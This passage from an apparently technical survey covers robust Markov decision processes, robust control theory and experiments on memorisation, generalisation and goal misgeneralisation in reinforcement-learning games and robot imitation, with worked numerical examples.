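The sum runs over all possible next states s′. An algorithm can start with any guess for V and reach the correct values by applying the right-hand side repeatedly. This method, called dynamic programming, assumes that the designer knows P. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust control of Markov decision processes with uncertain transition matrices*, point out that estimates of P are often far from accurate and that the best policy can be very sensitive to those estimates.

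In a robust Markov decision process, the designer specifies a set 𝒫(s, a) of possible transition probabilities for each state and action, and the Bellman equation uses the worst member of each set:

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ · min over P in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ P(s′) V(s′) ]

Suppose a robot can take a sure reward of 0.6 or try for a prize of 1. The designer's best estimate of the chance of winning the prize is 0.7, but the true value may be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.8. A robot using the ordinary equation compares 0.6 with 0.7 and tries for the prize, whereas one using the robust equation compares 0.6 with 0.5, the lowest value in the range, and takes the sure reward. Taking the sure reward yields 0.1 less per attempt on average than trying for the prize if the estimate is right, and 0.1 more if the true chance is 0.5.

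*On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) restates a central result that each application of this equation's right-hand side multiplies the largest error in V by at most γ, as in the ordinary case. With γ = 0.9, the error falls below 1 per cent of its initial size after 44 rounds. Each round also requires a search for the worst probabilities. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2003), in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, describe sets for which this search adds almost no computation.

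### Rectangularity

The robust equation finds the minimum separately for each state and action. This is correct only if the worst case for one state and action does not restrict the worst case for another, an assumption called rectangularity. *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) proved that, under this assumption, all the main results of dynamic programming have robust counterparts.

Different versions of the assumption can give very different answers. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) uses an example that amounts to a choice between two doors. The left door leads to a reward of 1 with probability p and the right door with probability 1 − p, and the robot then returns to choose again. With γ = 0.9 and two steps per attempt, the best guaranteed return depends on what the designer assumes about p.

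| Assumption | Best policy | Guaranteed return |
|---|---|---|
| Each door has its own unknown probability, from 0 to 1 | Any | 0 |
| Both doors depend on one p, from 0 to 1 | Choose a door at random every time | 2.37 |
| p is either exactly 0 or exactly 1 | Choose at random once, then repeat a success or switch after a failure | 4.29 |

The robust equation above makes the assumption in the first row, which allows both doors to be bad at once. In the second row, making one door worse makes the other better, so a random choice succeeds half the time even in the worst case. Memory does not help there, because p may be 0.5, in which case past results give no information about which door is better. In the third row, p can be learned from a single attempt, and the best policy remembers the result, much like the process of elimination in the picture game.

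Grand-Clément proves that a policy without memory is enough if the uncertainty is independent between states and the uncertainty set is convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its members. The policy may have to choose at random, as in the second row. If the uncertainty links different states, even calculating the worst-case return of a single policy can be NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case in reasonable time.

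### Random actions as protection

Some standard algorithms give a degree of robustness without explicitly calculating the worst case. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which includes the soft actor-critic algorithm, adds a bonus to the reward for randomness in the policy's actions. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) proves that maximising the reward plus this bonus is equivalent to maximising the worst-case return over a certain set of changed rewards.

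Their simplest example has two actions, worth 2 and 1. Suppose an opponent may replace these values with r₁ and r₂, as long as

e^(2 − r₁) + e^(1 − r₂) ≤ 2

The opponent can then lower one reward only by raising the other. If a policy always takes the first action, the opponent can reduce its return almost to 2 − ln 2, or about 1.31. The maximum-entropy policy takes the first action 73 per cent of the time, and no permitted change brings its average return below 1.62. With the original rewards, it earns an average of 1.73, compared with 2 for the policy that always takes the first action.

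Eysenbach and Levine proved a weaker result for changes in the dynamics. The maximum-entropy score is a lower bound on the worst-case return, but only if training uses a modified, more pessimistic reward. This reward depends on how random the dynamics are in each state, which is usually hard to estimate. The bound covers a larger set of changes when the policy's actions are more random.

In one experiment, a simulated robot had to insert a peg into a hole, and a search program moved the hole to the worst position within a given distance. The standard and maximum-entropy policies both succeeded nearly 100 per cent of the time when the shifts were small. At 1.5 and 2 centimetres only the maximum-entropy policy worked, and beyond that both failed. The maximum-entropy policy had learned many routes to the hole, whereas the standard policy always used the same one.

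Adding randomness regardless of the information available to the policy can also do harm. Ghosh and colleagues describe a tree of left and right turns with a goal at either the far left or the far right, each equally likely. The best policy without memory picks a side at random at the top and then keeps turning the same way, so it reaches the goal half the time. In a tree with 20 turns, a policy that also takes a wrong turn 10 per cent of the time at each lower level succeeds in only about 7 per cent of attempts. A uniform bonus for randomness encourages random choices at all 20 turns, although only the first turn should be random.

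### The amount of data a robust policy needs

In distributionally robust reinforcement learning, the algorithm has to estimate the nominal probabilities (the designer's best estimate, 0.7 in the prize example) from samples. The uncertainty set contains every distribution within a distance σ of the nominal one. One common measure of distance is total variation, which for the prize is the difference between two probabilities, so a set that reaches from 0.7 down to 0.5 needs σ = 0.2. Another is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. A set defined this way excludes any distribution that gives positive probability to an outcome with zero probability under the nominal model. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) addresses sets defined by KL divergence.

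*Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) settles how many samples are necessary for total variation sets when the aim is the highest average reward per step over an unlimited run. Let S and A be the numbers of states and actions, and ε the permitted error in the average reward. H₀ and H_σ measure how much the starting state matters for later rewards, without and with the uncertainty. Leaving out constant and logarithmic factors, the number of samples is

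S·A·min(H₀, H_σ) / ε²

if ε is larger than σH₀. For a smaller ε, there is an additional term:

S·A·σ·H_σ² / ε²

For example, with 1,000 state-action pairs, H₀ = 10, H_σ = 40, σ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the first term is one million and the second is eight million, so robustness makes the total about nine times as large. If the designer needs only a rough answer, robustness adds almost nothing to the total, because the uncertainty changes the average reward by less than the permitted error.

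These counts assume that the algorithm can sample any action in any state from a simulator, and that the uncertainty for each state and action is independent. A physical robot must reach a state before it can collect data there. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* does not resolve that case, or the case where uncertainty is linked across states.

### An optimal controller with no margin for error

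Control engineers met a similar problem in the 1970s, in systems with continuous states such as aircraft. They had a complete theory of linear-quadratic control, and the resulting rules tolerated large errors when the controller could observe the whole state. In continuous time, the system stays stable if the motors respond with at least half the expected strength, with no upper limit.

Linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, the version for noisy sensors, applies the same rule to an estimate of the state. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) proved that it has no guaranteed margin, though engineers had hoped for one similar to the original's.

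The proof is a counterexample with two state variables, x₁ and x₂:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w, dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w

Both variables grow if the controller does nothing. The motor command u acts only on x₂, the sensor measures only x₁, with some noise, and w is a random disturbance. The penalty on errors in the state, relative to the penalty on motor effort, is q, and the strength of the disturbance relative to the sensor noise is s. The optimal controller multiplies its estimate of x₁ + x₂ by f = 2 + √(4 + q), and corrects that estimate after each sensor reading with a strength of d = 2 + √(4 + s).

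Now suppose the real motor multiplies every command by m, while the controller assumes m = 1. The system can be stable only if

1 + (1 − m)·f·d > 0, which means m < 1 + 1/(f·d)

With q = s = 60, f and d are both 10, so a motor more than 1 per cent too strong makes the system unstable. With q = s = 9,996, f and d are both 102, and the margin falls to about 0.01 per cent. Increasing q and s further can make the margin arbitrarily small.

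In this example, the controller makes very strong corrections based on its predictions of how its own commands will affect the system, so a slight mismatch between the predicted and actual effects feeds back into the next command. Many LQG controllers have good stability margins, but Doyle showed that optimality alone does not guarantee them, so the designer has to check each case. The same caution applies to a learned policy that maximises expected return in a single simulator, because its training also optimises an average for one assumed model.

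### H-infinity control and the small-gain theorem

Engineers responded by making tolerance to errors part of the design goal. H-infinity control does this by limiting how much the system can amplify a disturbance. In the pole example with feedback, the error follows x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + w(t). Independent random pushes with a standard deviation of 0.1 gave x a standard deviation of 0.115. A constant push of 0.1 is worse, because x settles at 0.2, twice the size of the push. If the push alternates between 0.1 and −0.1, x only swings between about 0.067 and −0.067.

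The H-infinity norm is the largest such ratio over all frequencies, which here is 2. It also gives a guarantee for any sequence of pushes, including one that an opponent chooses. If x starts at zero, then

Σ x(t)² ≤ 2² · Σ w(t)²

An H-infinity controller keeps this factor below a chosen limit. For a correction u = −kx, the factor is 1/(1 − |1.1 − k|), provided that |1.1 − k| is less than 1. The factor is 10 for k = 0.2, 2 for k = 0.6 and 1 for k = 1.1. Linear-quadratic control instead minimises an average over random disturbances, and a low average can hide a large response to one particular disturbance pattern.

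The same number also measures tolerance to errors in the model. Suppose the true system contains an unknown extra effect Δ that turns x into an additional push:

x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + Δ[x](t) + w(t)

If Δ amplifies signals by at most δ, then the size of a disturbance that travels from x through Δ and back to x is multiplied by at most 2δ. If 2δ is less than 1, the disturbance shrinks on each trip and its total effect stays finite. This is a case of the small-gain theorem, under which a loop of two stable systems is stable if the product of their amplification factors is less than 1.

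In this example, the theorem guarantees stability for any Δ with a factor below 0.5, even if its effect is nonlinear or changes over time. This limit is exact when Δ multiplies x by a positive number. At 0.4, the error still shrinks by 10 per cent per step, although the worst amplification rises from 2 to 10, and at 0.5 errors no longer fade. The limit is stricter than necessary when the multiplier is negative. Multiplying x by −0.9, for example, gives x(t+1) = −0.4x(t) + w(t), which is stable even though 0.9 is far above the limit.

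### Limits from instability and delay

Some fragility comes from the system itself, so no controller can remove it. Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, explain this with a person who balances a stick upright on one hand. If the person does nothing, a small tilt grows in proportion to e^(λt), where

λ = √( (M + m)g / (M·l) )

M is the mass of the arm, m the effective mass of the stick, g the acceleration due to gravity, and l the effective length, which is two-thirds of the actual length. A shorter stick has a larger λ and so falls faster. The person reacts after a delay τ, typically about 0.3 seconds for a task guided by sight.

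Leong and Doyle proved that the worst-case amplification of errors in what the person sees is at least e^(λτ). This is the factor by which a tilt grows before any response to it can begin. With their values for the masses, the formula gives these minimum amplifications:

| Length of stick | λ per second | Delay 0.2 s | Delay 0.3 s | Delay 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 cm | 3.2 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 4.9 |
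| 38 cm | 6.4 | 3.6 | 6.7 | 24 |
| 15 cm | 10.1 | 7.5 | 20 | 153 |

The pole that moves in steps has the same kind of limit. Its tilt grows by a factor of 1.1 between one reading and the response to it, and no choice of k reduces the worst-case amplification of sensor errors below 1.1. Leong and Doyle's proof covers linear controllers, but a neural network faces the same obstacle because it also cannot respond to a tilt before the reading arrives. Executing actions in chunks adds delay even with instant sensors and motors.

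The minimum also depends on where the person looks. For the 150 cm stick and a delay of 0.3 seconds, it is 2.6 if the person watches a point at or above the effective length of one metre, but about 16 if they can see only a point half a metre up. That is worse than for a stick half as long, where the minimum is about 3.9 if the person watches the upper part. At some swing frequencies, the lower point barely moves even though the stick does, so the person gets little information about the tilt.

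A controller also can't perform well at every frequency in such an unstable system. Reducing the amplification in one frequency range increases it in another, which engineers call the waterbed effect. Leong and Doyle use this effect to explain why the sticks people balance sway more widely as the task gets harder. Training can still bring a controller closer to these limits, and practice may shorten a person's reaction time. To improve further, the designer has to change the system by using a faster sensor, a better viewpoint or a longer stick.

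### Is worst-case design too cautious?

Critics of worst-case design object that it gives up too much performance to protect against unlikely conditions. The robot that takes the sure 0.6 loses 0.1 per attempt if the original estimate was right. If all values from 0.5 to 0.8 are equally likely, the prize still yields 0.65 on average. The guarantee also covers only the values in the uncertainty set. If the designer allows for values from 0.62 to 0.78 and the truth is 0.5, the robust policy goes for the prize and averages less than the sure reward.

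One response is to base the set on data. A separate paper, also called *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, uses a confidence region, which contains the true probabilities with a chosen level of confidence. Grand-Clément notes that the policy then achieves its guaranteed return with at least the same probability. The region shrinks as data accumulates, so the policy becomes less cautious. After 80 attempts with a 70 per cent success rate, a 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 0.8, and the two options are about equal in the worst case. After 400 attempts at the same rate, it runs from about 0.655 to 0.745, and the robust policy chooses the prize.

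Another approach is to rule out implausible combinations of conditions. A floor's friction affects every step a robot takes, but a rectangular uncertainty set lets the floor be slippery or sticky at each point independently, whichever is worse. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) instead builds all the transition probabilities from a small number of shared factors. Uncertainty in one factor then affects many states together, and the best robust policy can still be deterministic.

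A designer can also change the criterion. *Regret Based Robust Solutions for Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Ahmed, Varakantham and colleagues, 2013) replaces the worst return with regret, the difference between what a policy earns and what the best policy would have earned in the same environment. Going for the prize has a maximum regret of 0.1, which occurs when the true chance is 0.5. Taking the sure reward has a maximum regret of 0.2, which occurs when the true chance is 0.8. A robot that has to pick one of the two to minimise its maximum regret should therefore go for the prize, although the set of possible values is the same as before.

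None of these replies helps with a condition that the data never covered, such as a wet floor when every recorded crossing was dry. Recording more dry crossings only narrows the confidence region for dry floors. The Bayesian approach has the same weakness, because its average is right only if the designer gave wet floors a realistic probability before training.

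## Experiments in games with added randomness and unseen levels

A policy can score well in training either by memorising its environment or by responding to what it observes. In a video game, researchers can find out which it does by changing the timing of a button press or the layout of a level.

### Memorising Atari games

The Arcade Learning Environment is a program that runs dozens of games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. Each game always starts in the same state, and the same actions always lead to the same outcome. Hausknecht and Stone (2015) explain in *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games* that the console had no built-in source of randomness. Programmers used a number generator that advanced once per frame, so a human player's delay before starting determined which numbers came up. A program that always starts at the same frame gets the same numbers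 every time.

Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, describe the Brute, an algorithm designed to exploit this. It builds a tree in which each node is a history, meaning every action and screen since the start of the game. It then repeats these steps:

1. Play a game from the root of the tree, choosing the action with the highest stored value at each node and occasionally a random one.
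2. Add the new histories to the tree, with the reward that followed each action. One sample per branch is enough, because the same action after the same history always has the same result.
3. Work backwards from the end of the game. The value of each action is its reward plus the highest value among the actions already tried at the next node.

Untried actions have a value of minus infinity, so the Brute normally replays the best game it has found. It takes random actions less often at nodes it has visited many times, which shifts the search towards less explored parts of the tree. The Brute does not generalise. If two histories lead to identical screens, it still treats them as separate nodes, and what it learns at one has no effect on the other. Even so, under an earlier evaluation protocol it outscored the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

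### Sticky actions

Machado and colleagues proposed sticky actions, in which the emulator repeats the previous action at each frame with probability 0.25 instead of carrying out the new one. This makes no difference while the player holds the same button. When the player changes buttons, the change takes effect on time with probability 0.75, one frame late with probability 0.19, and later still with probability 0.06. The average delay is a third of a frame, or less than 6 milliseconds at 60 frames per second.

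Suppose a memorised sequence contains 20 changes of action that must each happen on an exact frame. The delays are independent, so the probability that the whole sequence runs as planned is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 per cent. A policy that chooses actions from the current screen can usually correct for a late jump with its next action.

Machado and colleagues trained the Brute and two learning algorithms for 50 million frames, with and without sticky actions. The learning algorithms were a deep Q-network (DQN) and Sarsa, an older algorithm that the researchers combined with hand-designed image features. The table gives average scores over the last 100 games of training, first without sticky actions and then with them.

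| Game | Brute | Sarsa | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 → 308 | 4,173 → 3,411 | 3,501 → 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 → 428 | 2,098 → 1,851 | 4,687 → 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 → 0.0 | 32.1 → 31.8 | 32.2 → 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 → 81 | 1,340 → 1,204 | 1,397 → 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 → 148 | 723 → 583 | 673 → 687 |

With sticky actions, the Brute lost 96 per cent of its score on Asterix and DQN lost 11 per cent. The Brute's score fell this far even though it had also trained with sticky actions, because each random delay creates a new history, and after a few delays the Brute is usually at a node with no stored values.

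Researchers had already tried to prevent memorisation by starting games either after a random number of steps in which the player does nothing or from a random point in a human's game. The game is still deterministic after that, so the Brute can memorise a separate sequence of actions for each starting state. Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still perform well under both schemes. In Freeway, the initial wait has no effect.

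Replacing some actions with random ones disrupts memorised sequences, but it can also penalise good policies. In Q\*bert, a single wrong hop can send the character off the edge of the pyramid. With sticky actions, a policy can release the controls before the character reaches the edge, so the last hop is unlikely to repeat for long enough to cause a fall.

### Memorising and randomised HyperNEAT agents

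Neural networks can also come to depend on a game repeating exactly. Hausknecht and Stone compared two sets of game-playing networks produced by HyperNEAT, a method that improves networks by simulated evolution. The memorising networks evolved in deterministic games, while the randomised networks evolved in games where a random action replaced the chosen one 0.5 per cent of the time, or roughly once every three seconds.

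Across 61 games, the memorising networks did better than the randomised networks when nothing was random. Their scores fell drastically when as few as 0.5 per cent of their actions were random. Randomly repeating earlier actions hurt them just as much but had very little effect on the randomised networks.

Random starts gave a less clear result. A wait of up to 499 frames changed the memorising networks' scores in every game except Pitfall, where they scored zero either way, but it also greatly reduced the randomised networks' scores. Both sets of networks had evolved from a single starting state. Random starts can therefore reveal weaknesses in a policy trained without them, even though they do not stop the Brute from memorising when it trains with them.

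The problem extends beyond Atari. *UniMASK* (2022) reports that a simple network fitted to a single recorded run did fairly well on standard simulated robot tasks, which suggests that these tasks contain too little randomness to test generalisation. Memorising one run led to extremely poor performance in a maze with random starting points and goals.

### Policies that memorise levels

Sticky actions test whether a policy can cope with small slips in a familiar game, not whether it can play a new level. In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) distinguished these two abilities using a maze game in which the player collects good objects and avoids bad ones. The best possible score in every maze is 2.1.

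In a second version of the game, a coin flip decided whether each object in a training maze was good or bad. The result stayed the same whenever that maze came up again, so a policy could do well only by memorising individual mazes. The test mazes kept the ordinary rules. The scores below are averages for the three best policies in each condition.

| Training mazes | Ordinary objects: training | Ordinary objects: test | Random objects: training | Random objects: test |
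|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

With ordinary objects, the training score was perfect in every row, so nobody could have predicted from it that the policies trained on ten mazes would fail in new ones. With random objects, the networks memorised 1,000 mazes almost perfectly. The same networks could therefore either memorise or generalise, depending on the training data.

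These policies used convolutional networks, which apply the same image filters everywhere on the screen. That suits a game in which an object's value does not depend on its position. After training on 1,000 ordinary mazes, networks without shared filters scored 1.6 in new mazes, compared with 2.0 for the convolutional networks.

Zhang and colleagues added sticky actions and random starting positions to the training mazes. Policies that failed in new mazes still scored highly in these randomised training mazes. A sticky action usually moves the player only a square or so off its normal path, and the policy can return because it has memorised the maze. Such a policy is closed-loop and robust to these slips but does not generalise. Training with sticky actions and random starts did not prevent memorisation either, although random starts slightly improved test scores. Zhang and colleagues therefore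 recommend separate test levels even for games that are already random.

### How many levels are enough?

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, measured this with CoinRun, a game they designed for the purpose. A character starts at the left end of each level and has to reach a coin at the right end without touching obstacles or monsters. A program generates the levels, so the supply is practically unlimited. The researchers trained policies with PPO for 256 million steps on different numbers of levels, then tested them on new levels. The table shows the percentage of levels solved, with the gap between training and test in percentage points.

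| Training levels | Three-layer network: training / test | Gap | Deeper network: training / test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 / 66.8 | 32.7 | 99.4 / 66.6 | 32.8 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 / 72.5 | 23.2 | 97.7 / 84.8 | 12.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 / 78.4 | 11.8 | 97.7 / 95.9 | 1.8 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 / 87.6 | 1.7 | 98.0 / 97.8 | 0.3 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 / 90.0 | 0.8 | 98.1 / 98.3 | −0.2 |

The deeper network generalised better when trained on 1,000 levels but had no advantage with 100. The number of levels needed also depends on the game. In a maze game where the policy saw only the area around the player, the gap was still about 12 points after training on 16,000 mazes and disappeared only at 128,000.

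With 500 training levels in CoinRun, replacing some actions at random or rewarding varied actions also improved test scores more than several standard remedies for overfitting, such as altering the images or penalising large network weights. This is consistent with the maze results, because randomness can improve generalisation without preventing memorisation. Randomness may also help more in CoinRun than in the mazes, because a random jump can take the character to parts of a level it would otherwise never reach.

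Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the test to the 16 games of Procgen. Policies overfitted small training sets in almost every game, and some needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. In many games, adding levels eventually raised the training score as well, perhaps because policies learned skills on easy levels that they could then use on harder ones.

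Another Procgen experiment imitated Atari games by training policies on a fixed sequence of levels, where they had to complete each level to reach the next. The policies became competent at the first several levels of most games. But when the levels came in random order, the policies performed poorly, which showed that they had learned almost nothing that applied to levels in general.

Test scores should also be compared with a baseline. In the Procgen version of CoinRun, policies trained without seeing the screen still earned 5 points out of 10, which means they reached the coin in about half the levels. If the original version of CoinRun is similar, solving 67 per cent of new levels after training on 100 is only a modest improvement on playing without seeing the screen. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018), policies trained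 on a single level of a game based on Zelda overfitted so much that they often scored lower on other levels than a policy that acted at random.

### The right skills and the wrong goal

Training on more levels helps a policy generalise only across features that vary between those levels. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the right end of the level, so a policy that goes right earns the same reward as one that seeks the coin, however many levels are used. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) moved the coin to random places after training. The policies still avoided obstacles and monsters, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

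Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where a policy earns little reward in a new environment because it competently pursues something other than the reward it was trained on. By contrast, a policy that gets stuck or walks into a monster has lost its skills. The difference matters for safety because a competent policy with the wrong goal can do more damage than one that does nothing useful.

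The score alone may not show whether a policy has learned to seek the goal. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a policy that trained on 100,000 levels and then collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels. A baseline agent collected it in 55.50 per cent, so most of the trained policy's successes probably came from running into the coin by chance. The trained policy did not seek out the coin, and its small advantage may have come from avoiding monsters and lava.

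It can be difficult to identify what a policy has learned instead of the intended goal. The CoinRun policies might have learned to head for the wall at the end of the level, or simply to go right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the character pass through the wall, and it kept going right in all 114 cases. PPO also trains a second network, the critic, to predict future reward, and its predictions were highest just before the wall. The policy and the critic had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin in the same training run.

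In another experiment, policies learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. They then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Both choices are consistent with the training data, in which the colour and the shape always appeared together. If the designer cares which one the policy follows, the training has to include cases where they appear separately.

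A small amount of variation in training can be enough once the designer knows what to vary. Placing the coin at random in only 2 per cent of CoinRun training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that policies trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could find coins anywhere. However, in a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese, policies kept heading for the top right corner unless the cheese had appeared across quite a large area during training.

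A policy can also learn to pursue a means to reward as a goal in itself. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the player earned a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the policies still took detours to collect keys they could not use.

Whether a habit of running right counts as a "goal" is debatable. Langosco and colleagues define the term formally by comparing how well two models explain a policy's movements, one that pursues some reward and one that follows fixed rules. In a small grid world, this method gave a probability above 99.9 per cent that a policy heading for the wrong square was pursuing a goal, and about 7 per cent for one that had memorised a route and got lost. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

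### Several kinds of randomness

Barsainyan, Lim and Liu (2025), in *STORI*, returned to Atari with a wider range of changes than sticky actions. They modified four games in four ways:

- Random actions sometimes replace the chosen ones.
- Random events occur whatever the player does.
- The rules or the visible information change partway through a game.
- Part of the screen or an important object is hidden.

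They tested DreamerV3 and STORM, two algorithms that learn a world model, which predicts what will happen next in the game, and use it to train a policy. Each algorithm trained for 100,000 steps in each version of each game. The results therefore show how well the algorithms learn under randomness, not how well a finished policy copes with randomness it has never met. These are the average scores for two of the games:

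| Game and change | DreamerV3 | STORM |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout, standard | 60.7 | 24.2 |
| Breakout, 30% of actions random | 8.7 | 9.2 |
| Breakout, 25% of hits on blocks do not count | 13.8 | 16.4 |
| Breakout, ball hidden for part of its path | 10.7 | 12.1 |
| Boxing, standard | 84.2 | 86.2 |
| Boxing, 30% of actions random | 39.3 | 29.5 |
| Boxing, opponent hidden 70% of the time | 56.5 | 52.7 |
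| Boxing, score and clock hidden | 86.9 | 85.2 |

Random actions reduced performance much more than sticky actions did for DQN, but the two experiments are not directly comparable. A sticky action usually causes only a short delay, whereas a random action can move the paddle in Breakout the wrong way. DQN also had far more training. Each average in the table comes from only three training runs, and DreamerV3's results in standard Breakout varied widely, with a standard deviation of 41.9.

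A policy can score well in a randomised game without being able to handle the randomness. In Bank Heist, where the player robs banks in a series of cities, DreamerV3 averaged 850 with the city blocks hidden most of the time, compared with 562 in the standard game. Its policies stayed near the city gates and moved between cities to rob the nearest banks, so they largely avoided the hidden areas. STORM's policies explored the cities more widely, and their average score fell from 1,016 in the standard game to 43 with the blocks hidden.

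Barsainyan and colleagues also checked whether the world models had learned how random the game was. In one version of Bank Heist, the player's car occasionally jumped to another city. Over 1,000 steps of the same repeated action, this raised the variance of the game's states by about 300, but the variance predicted by both models rose by less than 0.02. The evidence is thin because the car had only a 0.001 probability of jumping at each step in the main experiments. In a separate test, the models' prediction errors grew five- to sevenfold after the game changed partway through.

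### Differences between games and physical systems

Most of these experiments vary either the randomness within an episode or the context, but a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen has to deal with both. Procgen's levels differ, but within a level the same actions always have the same effect. Its test levels also come from the same generator as its training levels, so they contain new arrangements of familiar parts, whereas a real kitchen may contain something that no training environment included.

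The amount of training is also unrealistic for a physical robot. At 50 actions per second, the 256 million steps used for CoinRun would take 59 days without a break. Policies trained on unlimited levels played about two million different levels, and nobody could build that many physical environments for a robot to train in.

Added noise in games is simpler than most physical disturbances. Sticky actions delay the agent's chosen action with a fixed probability, independently at each step, whereas a worn gear affects every movement and gets worse over time. The noise is also not aimed at a policy's weaknesses, unlike the opponents that researchers have trained to beat strong Go programs.

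Game images are also unusually clean. *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found that policies generalised well in standard simulated tasks when the training data were varied enough, but overfitted more when their observations came from natural images. This suggests that simulated tasks contain relatively little noise and few misleading patterns. If so, the number of training levels needed to perform equally well on unseen levels of a game may be too low for a robot that relies on a camera.

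## Experiments on replaying actions and acting without new observations

Memorised button presses fail in Atari games once the timing varies slightly. Some robot experiments seem to conflict with this, since many recorded movements succeed when a robot repeats them without feedback, and many cloned policies do better when they observe less often.

### Replaying recorded demonstrations

*DexArena* (Ping, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested replay on 4,112 successful demonstrations of 30 simulated tasks, such as opening a drawer, pouring beads and inserting a plug. People had controlled the robot's arms and hands with a virtual-reality headset and gloves. The researchers restored the starting state of each demonstration and ran the recorded actions without feedback. The replay succeeded in 3,222 cases, or 78 per cent. The rate ranged from 98 per cent for opening and closing things to 65 per cent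 for insertion and assembly.

These failures happened without any outside disturbance. Ping and colleagues explain that tiny differences in how the simulator computes contact forces can accumulate during a replay. A drawer's rails keep it on course even if the hand is slightly out of place, whereas a plug that is slightly out of place hits the edge of the socket.

The test also favoured replay, because every recording had already worked once from exactly the same starting state. The best of six trained policies averaged only 61 per cent on the same tasks, but it had to handle new starting positions, where a replay would reach for where the object used to be.

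On a physical robot, a recording of movements also leaves out how hard the tool should press. In *Interaction Latents as Actions for Contact-Rich Manipulation*, Zheng, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested learned policies that planned movement and touch together. One policy made 37 per cent of its celery cuts successfully, but this fell to 10 per cent when the researchers removed touch from the plan, even though the policy still received touch readings. The same change reduced success at peeling cucumbers from 50 to 20 per cent. These policies used feedback, so the experiment does not measure replay directly, but it suggests that copying a movement is not enough when the task depends on force.

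### Why do policies do better when they observe less often?

Cloned policies often execute action chunks for half a second to a second before taking a new observation. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual pattern, in which success rises as the execution horizon grows, peaks at an intermediate horizon and then falls. Success falls because the robot acts on increasingly outdated information. The initial rise is surprising, because a policy that observes before every action has more information, and in reinforcement learning the best robot policies usually observe as often as they can.

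Action chunks help on physical robots partly because computation is slow. A large network can take longer to choose an action than the robot takes to carry it out, and a chunk keeps the robot moving in the meantime. But slow computation cannot explain why chunks also help in simulators that pause while the policy computes.

Park and Levine found an extreme case in two simulated tasks. Policies that predicted one action from each observation almost completely failed, while policies that predicted 25 actions and executed them all, which took half a second, did far better. The scripted demonstrator imitated features of human movement, including smooth random paths, varied strategies and occasional mistakes. Every second, the simulator could generate 200,000 steps, or more than an hour of robot time, so the policies trained on a constant supply of new data.

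A shortage of data therefore cannot explain the failure. Researchers have mainly debated two other causes: errors that compound when a policy reacts to its own mistakes, and demonstrators who use memory that the policy lacks.

### Compounding errors

Demonstrations rarely show how to recover from a cloned policy's errors, so a small error can take the robot to a slightly unfamiliar state. There the policy may make a larger error, which takes the robot to an even less familiar state. Executing a chunk of actions without new observations gives the policy fewer chances to react badly to its own mistakes.

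The stable system from earlier, x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + u(t), shows how this can happen. If every demonstration keeps x at zero by doing nothing, a policy that has learned the rule u = 0.7x reproduces the demonstrations perfectly. But if x is slightly off zero, the rule gives x(t+1) = 1.2x(t), so the error grows by 20 per cent per step.

Now suppose the policy observes x once and plans five actions: 0.7x, 0.35x, 0.175x and so on. Each is half the previous one, because the policy wrongly expects the error to halve at every step. The first action still makes the error worse, but the later ones are too small to outweigh the system's own tendency to shrink it. Starting from an error of 1, the results are:

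| Steps | One action per observation | Five actions per observation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 6.2 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 38 | 0.004 |

This works only because the system is stable. With 1.1 in place of 0.5, the same five actions would multiply the error by about 3.5 in every chunk.

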